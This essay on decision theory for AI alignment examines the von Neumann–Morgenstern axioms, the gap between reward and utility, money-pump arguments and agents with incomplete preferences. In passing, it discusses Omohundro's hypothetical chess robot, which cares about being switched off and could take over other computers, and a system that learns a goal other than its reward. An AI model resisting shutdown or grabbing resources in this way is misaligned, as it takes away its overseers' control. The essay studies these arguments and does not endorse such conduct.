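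The disagreement is partly about how far a summary can be trusted outside the cases it was fitted to. Dietrich and List cite the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who accepts models that predict choices without matching the processes behind them when researchers care only about a limited range of cases chosen in advance. For unforeseen cases, he recommends models whose inner workings also match. The two chess programs illustrate his point. If a tournament began counting draws as losses, an engineer could change how the searching program scores a draw, and its play would change throughout the game. The table would need new moves written into it, position by position. Alignment writers worry most about unforeseen cases, so they have a reason, which economists usually lack, to care about the difference.

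### Why reward is not the trained system's utility

In reinforcement learning, the designers write the objective themselves, but Levine warns that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt the goal the reward expresses. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes this "reward hypothesis" in full and adopts it as an assumption, while noting that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment. The hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express, not whether a trained system will adopt them.

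In the chess example, the designers' scores imply that a draw is worth 0.5 on the scale from loss to win, and the program's choices imply 0.65. Only the second number is the program's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for a draw. The scores are an input to training, and training can produce a program whose choices fit some other function. Designers may not want the reward for its own sake. The 2022 work gives the example of a hiker looking for a stream, whose reward increases as he gets closer to the water. Similarly, chess designers who care only about winning could reward captures to speed up learning, and they might end up with a program that captures pieces when it should be checkmating.

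Rewards also differ from utilities in that adding a constant to the reward for every move can change which games are best, whereas adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome changes nothing, as the earlier example showed. Suppose the designers add 0.01 per move to their scores. A win in 40 moves now totals 1.40, but a draw that lasts 150 moves totals 1.50, so a program that maximizes total reward would choose the long draw over the quick win.

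A reward belongs to a single step of a game, while utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem belongs to an outcome. To get from one to the other, designers must treat the whole game as the outcome and add up its rewards. They often multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that rewards count for less the later they come. Most utility functions over whole games cannot be written as a sum like this.

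Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), identified the condition that makes the split possible. They keep the four VNM axioms and add a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be any two ways that things could continue. For each step there must be a γ such that, whatever A and B are,

1/(1+γ) · (t then A) + γ/(1+γ) · B ∼ 1/(1+γ) · (t then B) + γ/(1+γ) · A

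When γ is 1, this describes two bets on a fair coin. One gives t followed by A on heads and B on tails, and the other swaps A and B. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the bets. Replacing each side with its expected utility, multiplying by 1+γ and rearranging gives

u(t then A) − γu(A) = u(t then B) − γu(B)

The difference is therefore the same whatever happens after t, so it can serve as the reward for that step, r(t), which gives u(t then A) = r(t) + γu(A). If γ is the same at every step and a sequence with no steps has utility 0, applying this rule repeatedly shows that the utility of a whole sequence is r(t₁) + γr(t₂) + γ²r(t₃) and so on.

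An agent can violate this axiom without making a mistake. Suppose a designer wants a program to open both games of a match with the same move, and does not care whether that move advances the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. Matching openings have a utility of 1 and mixed openings 0. These preferences satisfy all four VNM axioms, and the program cannot be money-pumped. But the value of advancing the king's pawn in the first game depends on what the program does in the second, so no fixed reward for that move is correct.

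Suppose each opening earns a reward that depends only on the move and on whether the game is the first or second. Together, the two matching programs then earn the same four rewards as the two mixed programs, so the matching programs cannot both score higher than the mixed ones. The designer can avoid this by letting the second game's reward depend on how the first one opened.

A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action, not on what came before. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that test whether a given task can be expressed and, if so, construct a reward for it. The results assume a finite environment that the designer knows exactly. Even when a suitable reward exists, the paper leaves open whether it would produce the right kind of thinking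 in the system as well as the right behavior. This is the same distinction as the one between a summary of choices and a goal inside the system.

### Shopping baskets and whole futures

Economists and alignment writers also tend to apply utility functions to different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists commonly treat options as bundles of goods, each described by a list of quantities. Philosophers more often treat them as states of the world. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a 2023 book chapter, gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred things he could not buy, such as Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 election or no hurricane striking Puerto Rico.

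Economists who study shopping usually add to the VNM theorem the assumptions that more of a good is better, that each extra unit adds less than the one before, and that the shopper has a fixed budget. Similarly, suppose a chess program has 8 minutes to divide between two difficult positions, and spending t minutes on either one raises its chance of winning by 5√t percentage points. Spending all 8 minutes on one position adds about 14 points, while spending 4 on each adds 20. The program should split its time evenly, and doing otherwise would be evidence against the model. The utility function is informative here because the assumptions about time and its returns rule out many choices.

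Omohundro's chess robot has preferences about whole futures, including futures in which someone switches it off or it takes over other computers. The assumptions about the shopper's preferences don't automatically carry over to this larger set of outcomes. The shopper also has a fixed budget, and the model gives her no way to steal more money. The robot's time and computing power depend partly on its own actions, so diminishing returns may not be enough to stop it from acquiring more. The robot does better with an extra computer as long as the computer increases its chance of winning at all and getting it doesn't sacrifice anything else the robot cares about.

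The axioms do not restrict what counts as an outcome, so a program can satisfy all four even if its preferences cover only wins, draws and losses in the current game. Being switched off affects its utility only by changing the result of that game, and has no effect once the game is over.

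## Money pumps for transitivity and independence

The chess programs in the previous section satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms by stipulation. The usual argument for expecting real systems to satisfy them relies on the *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The idea dates from 1955, when the philosopher Donald Davidson and two colleagues described a job candidate whose preferences among three professorships were circular. The best-known pumps for transitivity and independence cost the agent only a cent or two, and an agent with foresight avoids both. Theorists have built better ones, but these depend on a disputed assumption about possibilities that are no longer open.

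### The pizza pump

The pizza customer in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A sensible-looking rule can produce these preferences, for example comparing pizzas on taste, price and healthiness and preferring whichever wins on two of the three.

| Rank | Taste | Price | Healthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom |
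| 2 | Pineapple | Mushroom | Onion |
| 3 | Mushroom | Onion | Pineapple |

Onion pizza beats pineapple on taste and healthiness, pineapple beats mushroom on taste and price, and mushroom beats onion on price and healthiness. Suppose a diner has a dollar and a waiter is about to hand her a slice of mushroom pizza.

| Offer she accepts | Slice | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | Mushroom | $1.00 |
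| Pineapple instead of mushroom, for 1 cent | Pineapple | $0.99 |
| Onion instead of pineapple, free | Onion | $0.99 |
| Mushroom instead of onion, free | Mushroom | $0.99 |

She ends up with her original slice and one cent less, and the waiter can repeat the offers. She would have done better to refuse them all. Any of the six possible rankings of the three toppings would have protected her.

Someone might prefer pineapple, but too weakly to pay a cent for it. Yudkowsky answers that the reader can substitute a stronger preference, such as not wanting one's house to burn down. Gustafsson's own arguments assume that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so some price is small enough to pay. If the smallest coin is too much, the price can be a small chance of losing that coin. The loss does not have to be money. In Omohundro's version, a traveler prefers Berkeley to San Francisco,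 San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes her time in taxis.

### Foresight, refusal and a better pump

The waiter's scheme works only on a customer who judges each offer as if no others would follow. Gustafsson finds it unconvincing because a customer who doesn't know about the later offers may lose money through ignorance rather than bad preferences.

Suppose the waiter announces all three swaps in advance and charges the cent for the last one. The customer can then reason backward. If she were holding onion, she would pay the cent to get mushroom. Accepting onion would therefore leave her with mushroom and one cent less, which she likes less than pineapple. So she takes the pineapple, refuses the onion, and gets a slice she prefers to her first one without paying anything.

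Gustafsson designed another money pump to exploit customers with foresight. The customer again starts with mushroom and knows all the offers in advance, but now the offers stop once she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the mushroom and pays 1 cent | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She swaps the mushroom for onion | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps the mushroom for pineapple | She keeps the mushroom for free |

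At offer 3 she would take the pineapple, so refusing offer 2 would get her pineapple. She prefers onion, so she would accept offer 2, and refusing offer 1 would therefore get her onion. She prefers mushroom to onion by more than a cent, so she pays the cent and keeps the slice she already had. By adding more such offers at the start, Gustafsson can raise her total payment above $1,000,000, as long as small changes in her wealth never alter her ranking of the pizzas.

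Paying the cent is sensible for a customer who expects to end up with onion otherwise. Gustafsson accepts this and blames her preferences, because only her own later choices would keep her from getting the mushroom for free. He also explains that the first offer she accepts should end the series because she then needs to trust her later judgment only as long as she has made no mistakes. In an alternative design, she has to predict what she would do after making a mistake, when she may no longer trust that judgment.

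Many people reply that an agent can simply refuse the trades. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes an agent that recognizes the pump and refuses the trade, even if this means choosing options that it disprefers at the time. To avoid the pump, the customer must refuse offer 1, then onion, and then pineapple. At offer 3 she holds a mushroom slice, prefers the pineapple one, and knows that no more offers will follow. Her only reason to refuse is that accepting would fit badly with the offers she has already turned down.

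### Preferences with ties

Transitivity rules out more than circles of strict preference, and Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic pump does not cover the other violations. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and likes her coffee sweet. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can tell one from three and prefers three. Her preferences violate transitivity because she is indifferent between neighboring cups but not between the first and the last. An exploiter cannot lead her around a circle in which she prefers each new cup to the one before.

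Gustafsson shows how to create a preference cycle by adding prices. Suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost 1 cent, and three lumps cost 2 cents. The agent prefers one lump to two because they taste the same to her and one is cheaper, and she prefers two to three for the same reason. But if the extra sweetness of three lumps over one is worth more than 2 cents to her, she also prefers three to one, which completes the cycle.

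This method assumes that a small price always breaks a tie. Someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston may still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson answers that a tie that survives a small price behaves like a preferential gap, where the agent ranks neither option at least as high as the other, and that his pump against gaps would also work against an agent with such a tie. The next section examines that pump.

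His other method avoids the assumption by using tickets. Someone will draw a red, white or blue ball, and each ticket gives the drinker a cup with the number of lumps shown.

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ticket 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ticket 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Ticket 1 gives her a cup she prefers to ticket 2's if the ball is red, and a cup she likes equally well if it is white or blue, so she should prefer ticket 1. Likewise, she should prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3 because she prefers its cup if the ball is blue, and ticket 3 to ticket 1 because she prefers its cup if the ball is white. If the three colors are equally likely, all the tickets offer the same chances of the same cups, so she ranks a lottery above itself. Mongin considered an earlier version of this method, from 2010, the most interesting attempt so far to extend the pump.

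### Two pennies and a switch

Many people's choices between Allais's gambles violate the independence axiom, because adding the same prospect to both options changes which one they prefer. In the simplified version below, the agent gets nothing if she doesn't win the prize.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 10/11 chance of $5 million |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

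People often take the certain million in choice 1 and the riskier option in choice 2. But choice 2 is choice 1 mixed with an 89% chance of nothing. Suppose the agent draws a ball from an urn with 89 white balls and 11 black ones. If the ball is white, she gets nothing, and if it is black, she gets the option she picked from choice 1. The safer option now has an 11% chance of paying $1 million, and the riskier one has a 10% chance (0.11 × 10/11) of paying $5 million.

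No utility function fits both answers, as with Allais's own gambles. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, each option's expected utility in choice 2 is 0.11 times its expected utility in choice 1, so the ranking cannot change.

Yudkowsky turns a similar pair of answers into a money pump, using slightly different odds. In a version with the odds above, a switch sets which option the agent will get if the ball is black, and it starts at the safer one.

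1. Before the draw, she faces choice 2 and prefers the riskier option, so she pays a penny to move the switch.
2. If the ball is white, she gets nothing and has wasted the penny.
3. If the ball is black, she faces choice 1 and now prefers the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

She loses one penny 89% of the time and two pennies 11% of the time. If she had left the switch alone, she would have received the same prize in every case and kept her money.

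Foresight saves her here too, because she can predict that she will move the switch back after a black ball and so won't pay the first penny. Gustafsson responds with a pump in which she starts with the riskier option. Before the draw, an exploiter offers to go away for a penny. If she refuses and the ball is black, he will offer to exchange her 10/11 chance of $5 million for a certain $1 million, for free. She knows that she would accept, so refusing now amounts to choosing an 11% chance of $1 million. She would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million, even if it costs her a penny, so she pays him. She could have kept the same gamble for free by refusing both offers, so she is a penny worse off whichever ball is drawn.

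This pump works against agents whose preference reverses when the white balls are added, but the axiom rules out more than reversals. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* gives the version the theorem needs: an agent who prefers X to Y must also prefer any mixture of X with a third lottery to the same mixture of Y. An agent could violate this by preferring the certain million in choice 1 and being indifferent in choice 2.

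Gustafsson reduces this case to the previous one by making the million slightly smaller, but still large enough for her to prefer it to the gamble in choice 1. She ranks an 11% chance of the full million equally with the 10% chance of $5 million, so an 11% chance of the reduced prize is worse than the 10% chance of $5 million. She must therefore prefer the riskier option in choice 2, and her preference reverses, as in the previous case. This step assumes transitivity, and that a smaller chance or a smaller prize makes a gamble worse.

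### Should unrealized possibilities matter?

The improved pumps for pizza and for gambles both assume what Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*. An agent satisfies this condition if its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. Once the ball turns out to be black, for example, the 89 white balls no longer affect the agent's choice. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that an agent that chooses this way and carries out its plans must satisfy independence.

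Mark Machina, another economist, rejected the assumption in 1989. He described a mother who has one treat that she cannot divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child. Abigail wins, and Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She answers that he has had his chance. Her choice depends on an outcome that did not happen, but few people would call her irrational, and Benjamin cannot make her keep tossing. Machina argued that people who violate independence care about how the parts of a gamble fit together. Requiring them to ignore the parts that did not happen assumes independence, which the pump is supposed to prove.

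A defender of independence can say that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail simply gets the treat" are different outcomes. The mother's preferences then satisfy independence and are consistent with separability. But if a theorist may always redescribe outcomes this way, no choice can count as a violation. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. The argument then depends on which differences it is rational to care about, which the axioms do not specify.

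The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a general strategy, resolute choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent compares complete plans at the start, chooses one and carries it out, even when it would otherwise prefer to switch partway through. The resolute gambler keeps the riskier option after a black ball because it was part of the plan she liked best, and she loses no pennies.

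Resolute choice helps the gambler more than the pizza customer. The gambler can rank her plans before the draw, but the customer prefers some other slice to each one she could choose, so she has no best plan. She can still rule out the plan that has her pay a cent for the mushroom slice she already has. If she settles on any other plan and keeps to it, she loses nothing.

Gustafsson considers six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all. One form requires the agent to choose against the preferences she has at the time, which he considers irrational. In another, adopting a plan changes her preferences, and he replies that she then escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences he was criticizing. In a third, the plan removes her ability to deviate from it. Gustafsson treats this as an extra option that was not in the original problem and that an exploiter could charge for.

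Two of the other forms have the agent care about sticking to her plans, or about not being pumped. He asks why a gambler who holds a black ball should care what she could have had earlier, since that opportunity is a sunk cost. The sixth form has the agent follow her plan only when she doesn't prefer to deviate, so it helps only agents with ties or preferential gaps.

Machina's mother is a good answer to the question about sunk costs because she seems to have a reason to care about how she reached her decision. It is less clear that the gambler has such a reason. The gambler is more like someone who promised herself that she would take a risk and now sees a certain million dollars in front of her.

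Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory formalizes the gambler's preferences. For a gamble with one prize, the agent multiplies the prize's utility by a weight r(p), which depends on the probability p of winning and reflects the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose that r(p) = p/(2 − p), and that nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of 1.15.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
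|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.833 × 1.15 = 0.958 |
| Choice 2 | 0.0582 × 1 = 0.0582 | 0.0526 × 1.15 = 0.0605 |

The agent takes the certain million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second, as many people do. Its ranking of gambles is complete and transitive, and violates only independence. Buchak argues that money pumps do not prove such an agent irrational. It can be resolute and stick to the plan it made at the start, or it can foresee its later choices and pick the best plan it expects to carry out. The second policy will sometimes cost it a penny, as in Gustafsson's pump, so anyone who defends that policy must deny that every such payment is a mistake.

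Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked on the theory of AI agents, raised a related objection to Yudkowsky's pump. After the chance event, Yudkowsky's gambler considers only the possibilities that remain, and Garrabrant thinks this is the mistake. He thinks reflectively stable agents, which would not choose to rewrite themselves, go on caring about possibilities that did not come true. He says that every argument for utility functions he knows of assumes the opposite. He accepts that a rational agent can have a utility function but denies that it must.

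A thought experiment shows why an agent might want to rewrite itself. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $50. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $1 million, but only if he predicts that it would have paid after tails. An agent that considers only what can still happen will refuse to pay after tails, so it gets nothing after heads. Before the toss, it would prefer to be an agent that pays, because that policy is worth $499,975 on average (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50).

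This is a good objection to separability but a weaker one to independence. The predictor rewards the agent for what it would do in the other case, whereas in the Allais draw the agent's choice after a black ball doesn't affect what happens after a white one. An agent that chooses the policy with the highest average payoff also still maximizes expected utility, but over policies instead of single choices. The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* argues that *updatelessness*, the idea behind Garrabrant's objection, invalidates separability and so undermines the whole chain of arguments in Gustafsson's book. Even if those arguments fail, updateless agents may have other reasons to satisfy independence.

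### Gustafsson's premises

*Money-Pump Arguments* is the fullest money-pump defense of the axioms. Gustafsson counts an argument as a money-pump argument for an axiom only if it shows that, in some possible situation, otherwise rational agents who violate the axiom would pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what offers were coming. His basic argument, against cyclic preferences, has six premises.

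| Premise | In words |
|---|---|
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. |
| Margin | If you prefer X to Y, you would still prefer X at some small cost. |
| Foresight | As long as you have made no mistakes, you predict your later choices and take them into account. |
| Separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. |
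| Possibility | Someone could actually make this series of offers. |
| No luck | If your preferences would force you to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. |

Even the fifth premise can be disputed. Suppose someone prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home, the last only because staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him a coward. "Staying home when Rome was the only alternative" can't be offered alongside mountaineering, so nobody could offer him the full cycle of trades. Gustafsson replies that he should care about cowardice, not the alternatives themselves, and that he can be offered a choice between mountaineering and staying home without cowardice.

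The money pump for completeness does not rely on any of the other axioms. The argument for transitivity relies on completeness, the argument for the strong form of independence relies on both, and the argument for continuity relies on all three. Anyone who rejects the completeness pump can therefore also reject the full axioms of transitivity and independence. The pumps against strict circles and outright reversals would still work, because they do not depend on completeness.

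Gustafsson admits that he has no true money pump for continuity. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. Like the quasi-exploitable agent that Bales describes, this person will pay to remove even the tiniest risk but gets something for the money each time. To call this irrational, Gustafsson needs an additional principle against payments that come arbitrarily close to pure exploitation. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one against pure exploitation, and calls the result "almost" a money-pump argument.

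Critics have also objected that money pumps would make even reasonable preferences count as irrational. Suppose someone offers you $1, then $2 instead, then $3, and so on forever, but if you accept every offer you have to give back all the money and pay a fee. Each offer is better than the last, so even a person who prefers more money to less seems bound to accept them all and lose. Gustafsson answers that foresight prevents this. If you would accept every later offer, accepting the first one would lead to a loss, so rationality cannot require you to accept them all. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. He therefore counts paying for what you could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but doesn't count missing out on a certain gain.

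### Irrational preferences in a working machine

Gustafsson does not assume that anyone is likely to meet a money pump, and he denies that his argument against circular preferences shows that avoiding them is useful or that having them is likely to do harm. Likelihood is irrelevant because, under the sixth premise, preferences are irrational if they would cause trouble in a single possible situation. But likelihood matters for predicting what a machine will do. If a pizza-ordering program has the customer's circular preferences but works in a kitchen that only ever stocks two toppings, its preferences are irrational by Gustafsson's standard, but they will never lose it any money.

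His objections to resolute choice also carry less weight for machines. Even if he is right that it is irrational to follow a plan one would now prefer to abandon, an engineer can write a program that compares complete plans at the start, stores the best one and executes it, and no pump in the book would work on it. Other programs satisfy separability by design. A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions, for example, chooses its move from the current position, regardless of how the game reached it. If such a program had circular preferences and someone made it the right offers, Gustafsson's pump would work on it. A later section covers the empirical questions of how often anyone makes such offers to real systems and whether training removes the preferences that would lose money.

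## The completeness axiom and agents with gaps in their preferences

Gustafsson's defense of the other axioms depends on completeness, but the axiom also matters in its own right. An agent that leaves some options unranked has no expected utility representation, but it may still avoid everything it would count as a loss. If capable agents of this kind are possible, step 1 of the alignment argument fails. Whether they are possible depends on how an agent chooses between options it does not rank.

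### An egg, an album and an extra dollar

Completeness rules out *preferential gaps*, in which an agent ranks neither of two options at least as high as the other. An agent with such a gap still has to do something when offered the two options, and it may toss a coin, just as an indifferent agent might. The choice alone therefore does not establish which attitude it has. Completeness can look trivial if we assume that every choice reveals either a preference or indifference.

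Thornley distinguishes indifference from a gap in preferences by improving one option slightly. Suppose someone is choosing between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills, and she doesn't mind which she gets. If we add an eleventh bill to one pot, she will prefer that pot. Now suppose she is choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, again with no preference. If we add a dollar to the egg, she may still have no preference between the egg and the album, even though she would rather have the egg with the dollar than without it. She is indifferent between the pots but has a gap in her preferences between the egg and the album.

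No single utility function can represent her preferences over the egg and the album. She has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without an added dollar. If "no preference" meant equal utility, the egg would have the same utility with the dollar as without it, but she prefers it with the dollar.

An observer who sees only choices can run this test too. Over many fresh choices, the agent might sometimes take the egg and sometimes the album, and keep doing so after we add the dollar to one of them, yet always take the dollar when it is free. A fixed utility function with random tie-breaking cannot produce that pattern.

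An agent with gaps in its preferences need not turn down good offers. A participant in an online debate about Thornley's argument pointed out that someone with a gap between an apple and a banana would still give up the apple for a banana and $10,000. He compared the gap to the spread between a dealer's buying and selling prices, where the dealer does not trade.

### Many utility functions instead of one

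Economists have doubted the completeness axiom since they began using it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had reservations, and in 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He wrote that the other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Duarte 2026, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*), meaning he doubted that even a perfectly rational agent would satisfy it.

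Aumann showed that an agent with incomplete preferences can still have a weaker kind of utility function. Whenever the agent prefers X to Y, the function gives X the higher expected utility. But X may also have the higher expected utility when the agent has no preference between the two.

The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found a representation that does work in both directions, which they published in 2004. They dropped completeness but kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and they assumed that the agent finds every lottery at least as preferred as itself. Preferences that satisfy these conditions correspond to a set U of utility functions:

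X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every utility function u in U

When a set U of utility functions represents an agent's preferences, the agent prefers X to Y if every function in U ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks X higher. The agent has a preference gap if some functions rank X higher and others rank Y higher. If U contains only one function, this reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

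Two functions are enough to represent the choice between the egg and the album.

| | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 100 | 50 |
| Egg and $1 | 101 | 51 |
| Egg and $60 | 160 | 110 |
| Album | 50 | 100 |

The two functions rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, even when a dollar is added to the egg. Both rank the egg with $60 above the album, so she prefers the egg once the payment is large enough. The average of the two functions is a utility function of Aumann's weaker kind. It matches all her preferences, but it also ranks some options she has no preference between. It assigns 75 to both the egg and the album and 76 to the egg with a dollar, so it ranks the egg with a dollar above the album, although she does not.

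Gaps can come from uncertain beliefs as well as from conflicting values. The 1963 Anscombe–Aumann framework derives an agent's probabilities for events, such as a particular horse winning a race, from its preferences. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops completeness from that framework and represents the preferences by a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on which event occurs. At least one member of the set must combine an ordinary probability distribution with an ordinary utility function. Representing the preferences using only such pairs requires a stronger axiom.

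Gaps create a new puzzle when an agent faces risk. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box is equally likely to hold either treasure, so the left box gives the same chances of slightly better prizes. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the actual contents of the two boxes. A principle called Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the left box, but another called Statewise Maximality does not, because the right box is certain not to hold a prize she likes less than the one in the left box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the first principle and rejects the second.

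The left box is also better under the multi-utility representation. Its expected utility is 76 under both functions in the table, while the right box's is 75 under both. She should therefore take the left box while the boxes are closed, though she could reasonably take either once they are open. An agent designed to ignore small rewards in one setting may thus still respond to them in another.

Economists have since treated incompleteness as measurable. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, define when one set of preferences is more incomplete than another, work out the effects on a simple investment decision, and design ways to elicit incompleteness that give people a reason to answer honestly. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each alternative an upper and a lower utility, so two alternatives may not be comparable. They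 show how to use choice data to refute the hypothesis that every consumer has complete preferences, even when the data contain only totals, and they apply their methods to the 2018 elections in Ohio.

Alignment researchers who learn human preferences from behavior usually assume a single reward or utility function, and so assume completeness. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider this a limitation because people's values may not reduce to a common scale. They suggest vector-valued or interval-valued utilities as alternatives.

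### The souring pump

The usual argument against gaps is a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Gustafsson discusses in his book. A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows both offers in advance.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It swaps A for B | It keeps A, and the offers end |
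| 2 | It swaps B for A− | It keeps B |

The agent has no preference against either swap. If it accepts both, it ends up with the egg minus a dollar when it could have kept the egg and the dollar. Decision theorists call the egg minus a dollar a *souring* of the egg, and they call this pair of swaps the single-souring money pump.

The agent could refuse either swap without acting against any of its preferences, so the pump is *non-forcing*. An agent with the circular pizza preferences can't do this in Gustafsson's pump, because it strictly prefers each step it takes.

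Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the chance of a loss. The agent never takes anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, the agent has turned down A. It prefers A to A−, so it refuses to swap B for A− and keeps the album.

The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes required the agent to choose against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never does if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its later choices and take them into account. The proof starts with the agent choosing between taking A and moving on to a choice between B and C, where these letters now stand for any three options.

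1. Suppose the rule did make the agent act against a preference after it moved on. It would have to forbid B, say, and leave only C, although the agent prefers B to C.
2. The rule forbids B only if the agent prefers A to B.
3. The agent then prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity it prefers A to C.
4. Both of the remaining options are therefore worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have taken A and never reached this choice, which contradicts the assumption that it moved on.

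The same reasoning covers longer series of offers, but it depends on the agent foreseeing them. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, and a thief unexpectedly takes the album and offers the egg minus either one dollar or two. The rule forbids both, so the agent has to break the rule or end up with nothing. Thornley answers that losses caused by ignorance of the offers are not evidence of a defect in the agent's preferences, and Gustafsson makes the same allowance when he designs his money pumps.

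Foresight also protects agents with gaps from some pumps that do not involve souring. One participant in the debate imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a penny to upgrade to B and another to upgrade to A. Thornley replied that an agent that knew the offers in advance would take A at the start, because taking C leads to A minus two cents.

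### The sweetening pump

Another rule is simpler because it requires no memory. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes agents that trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they already have. Such an agent keeps the egg when offered the album, so the souring pump never starts.

This rule fails when the later offer is an improvement. Let A+ be the egg plus a dollar, and suppose the agent also has a gap between the album and A+.

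| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It swaps A for B | It keeps A, and the offers end |
| 2 | It swaps B for A+ | It keeps B |

The agent refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. It keeps the egg, but accepting both swaps would have given it the egg and a dollar, which it strictly prefers. Its strategy is therefore dominated, even though no one has taken anything from it.

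Thornley raised this case against Wentworth's rule, but it also shows a limit of Thornley's own rule. Read literally, his rule covers options that the agent turned down earlier, and at the first offer the agent has not yet turned anything down. The agent predicts that it might later choose either the album or A+, and it has a preference gap between the egg and the album, so neither its preferences nor the rule clearly requires it to give up the egg. To be sure of avoiding the loss, it needs to compare whole plans.

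### Petersen's rule for whole plans

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that covers both pumps. The paper distinguishes *unexploitable* agents, whose preferences never compel them to accept a sure loss, from *opportunistic* agents, who never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when their preferences would allow it. The rule is meant to guarantee opportunism, the stronger property.

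At each point, the agent discards every plan still open to it that is strictly worse than another open plan, along with any plan it ranks equally with a discarded one. From those that remain, it removes any plan that was strictly worse than some plan available earlier. It may follow any plan that is left.

In the souring pump, the agent has three plans, which lead to A, B and A−. It discards A− because A is better, and may choose either of the others. If it swaps the egg for the album, A is no longer available, and comparing only B and A− would let it take either. The last part of the rule excludes A− because it is worse than A, which was available at the start. In the sweetening pump, the plans lead to A, B and A+, and the rule discards A. The agent therefore accepts the first swap, after which it may keep the album or take the egg and the dollar.

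Petersen requires a condition weaker than transitivity, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. It rules out any cycle in which the agent weakly prefers each option to the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. Preferences meet this condition exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of them. An agent that meets it and makes the comparisons described above among its currently available options cannot be exploited even if it never looks ahead, at least when there are no chance events.

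Petersen proves that the full rule makes agents opportunistic under several theories of how to choose over time. For an agent that picks its favorite plan afresh at each step, the result holds as long as the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. For an agent that reasons backward from its predicted later choices, the result holds without this restriction. However, he shows that such an agent can still end up with a dominated outcome if the rule omits the part that refers to earlier plans. A resolute agent, which chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it, avoids this problem by construction.

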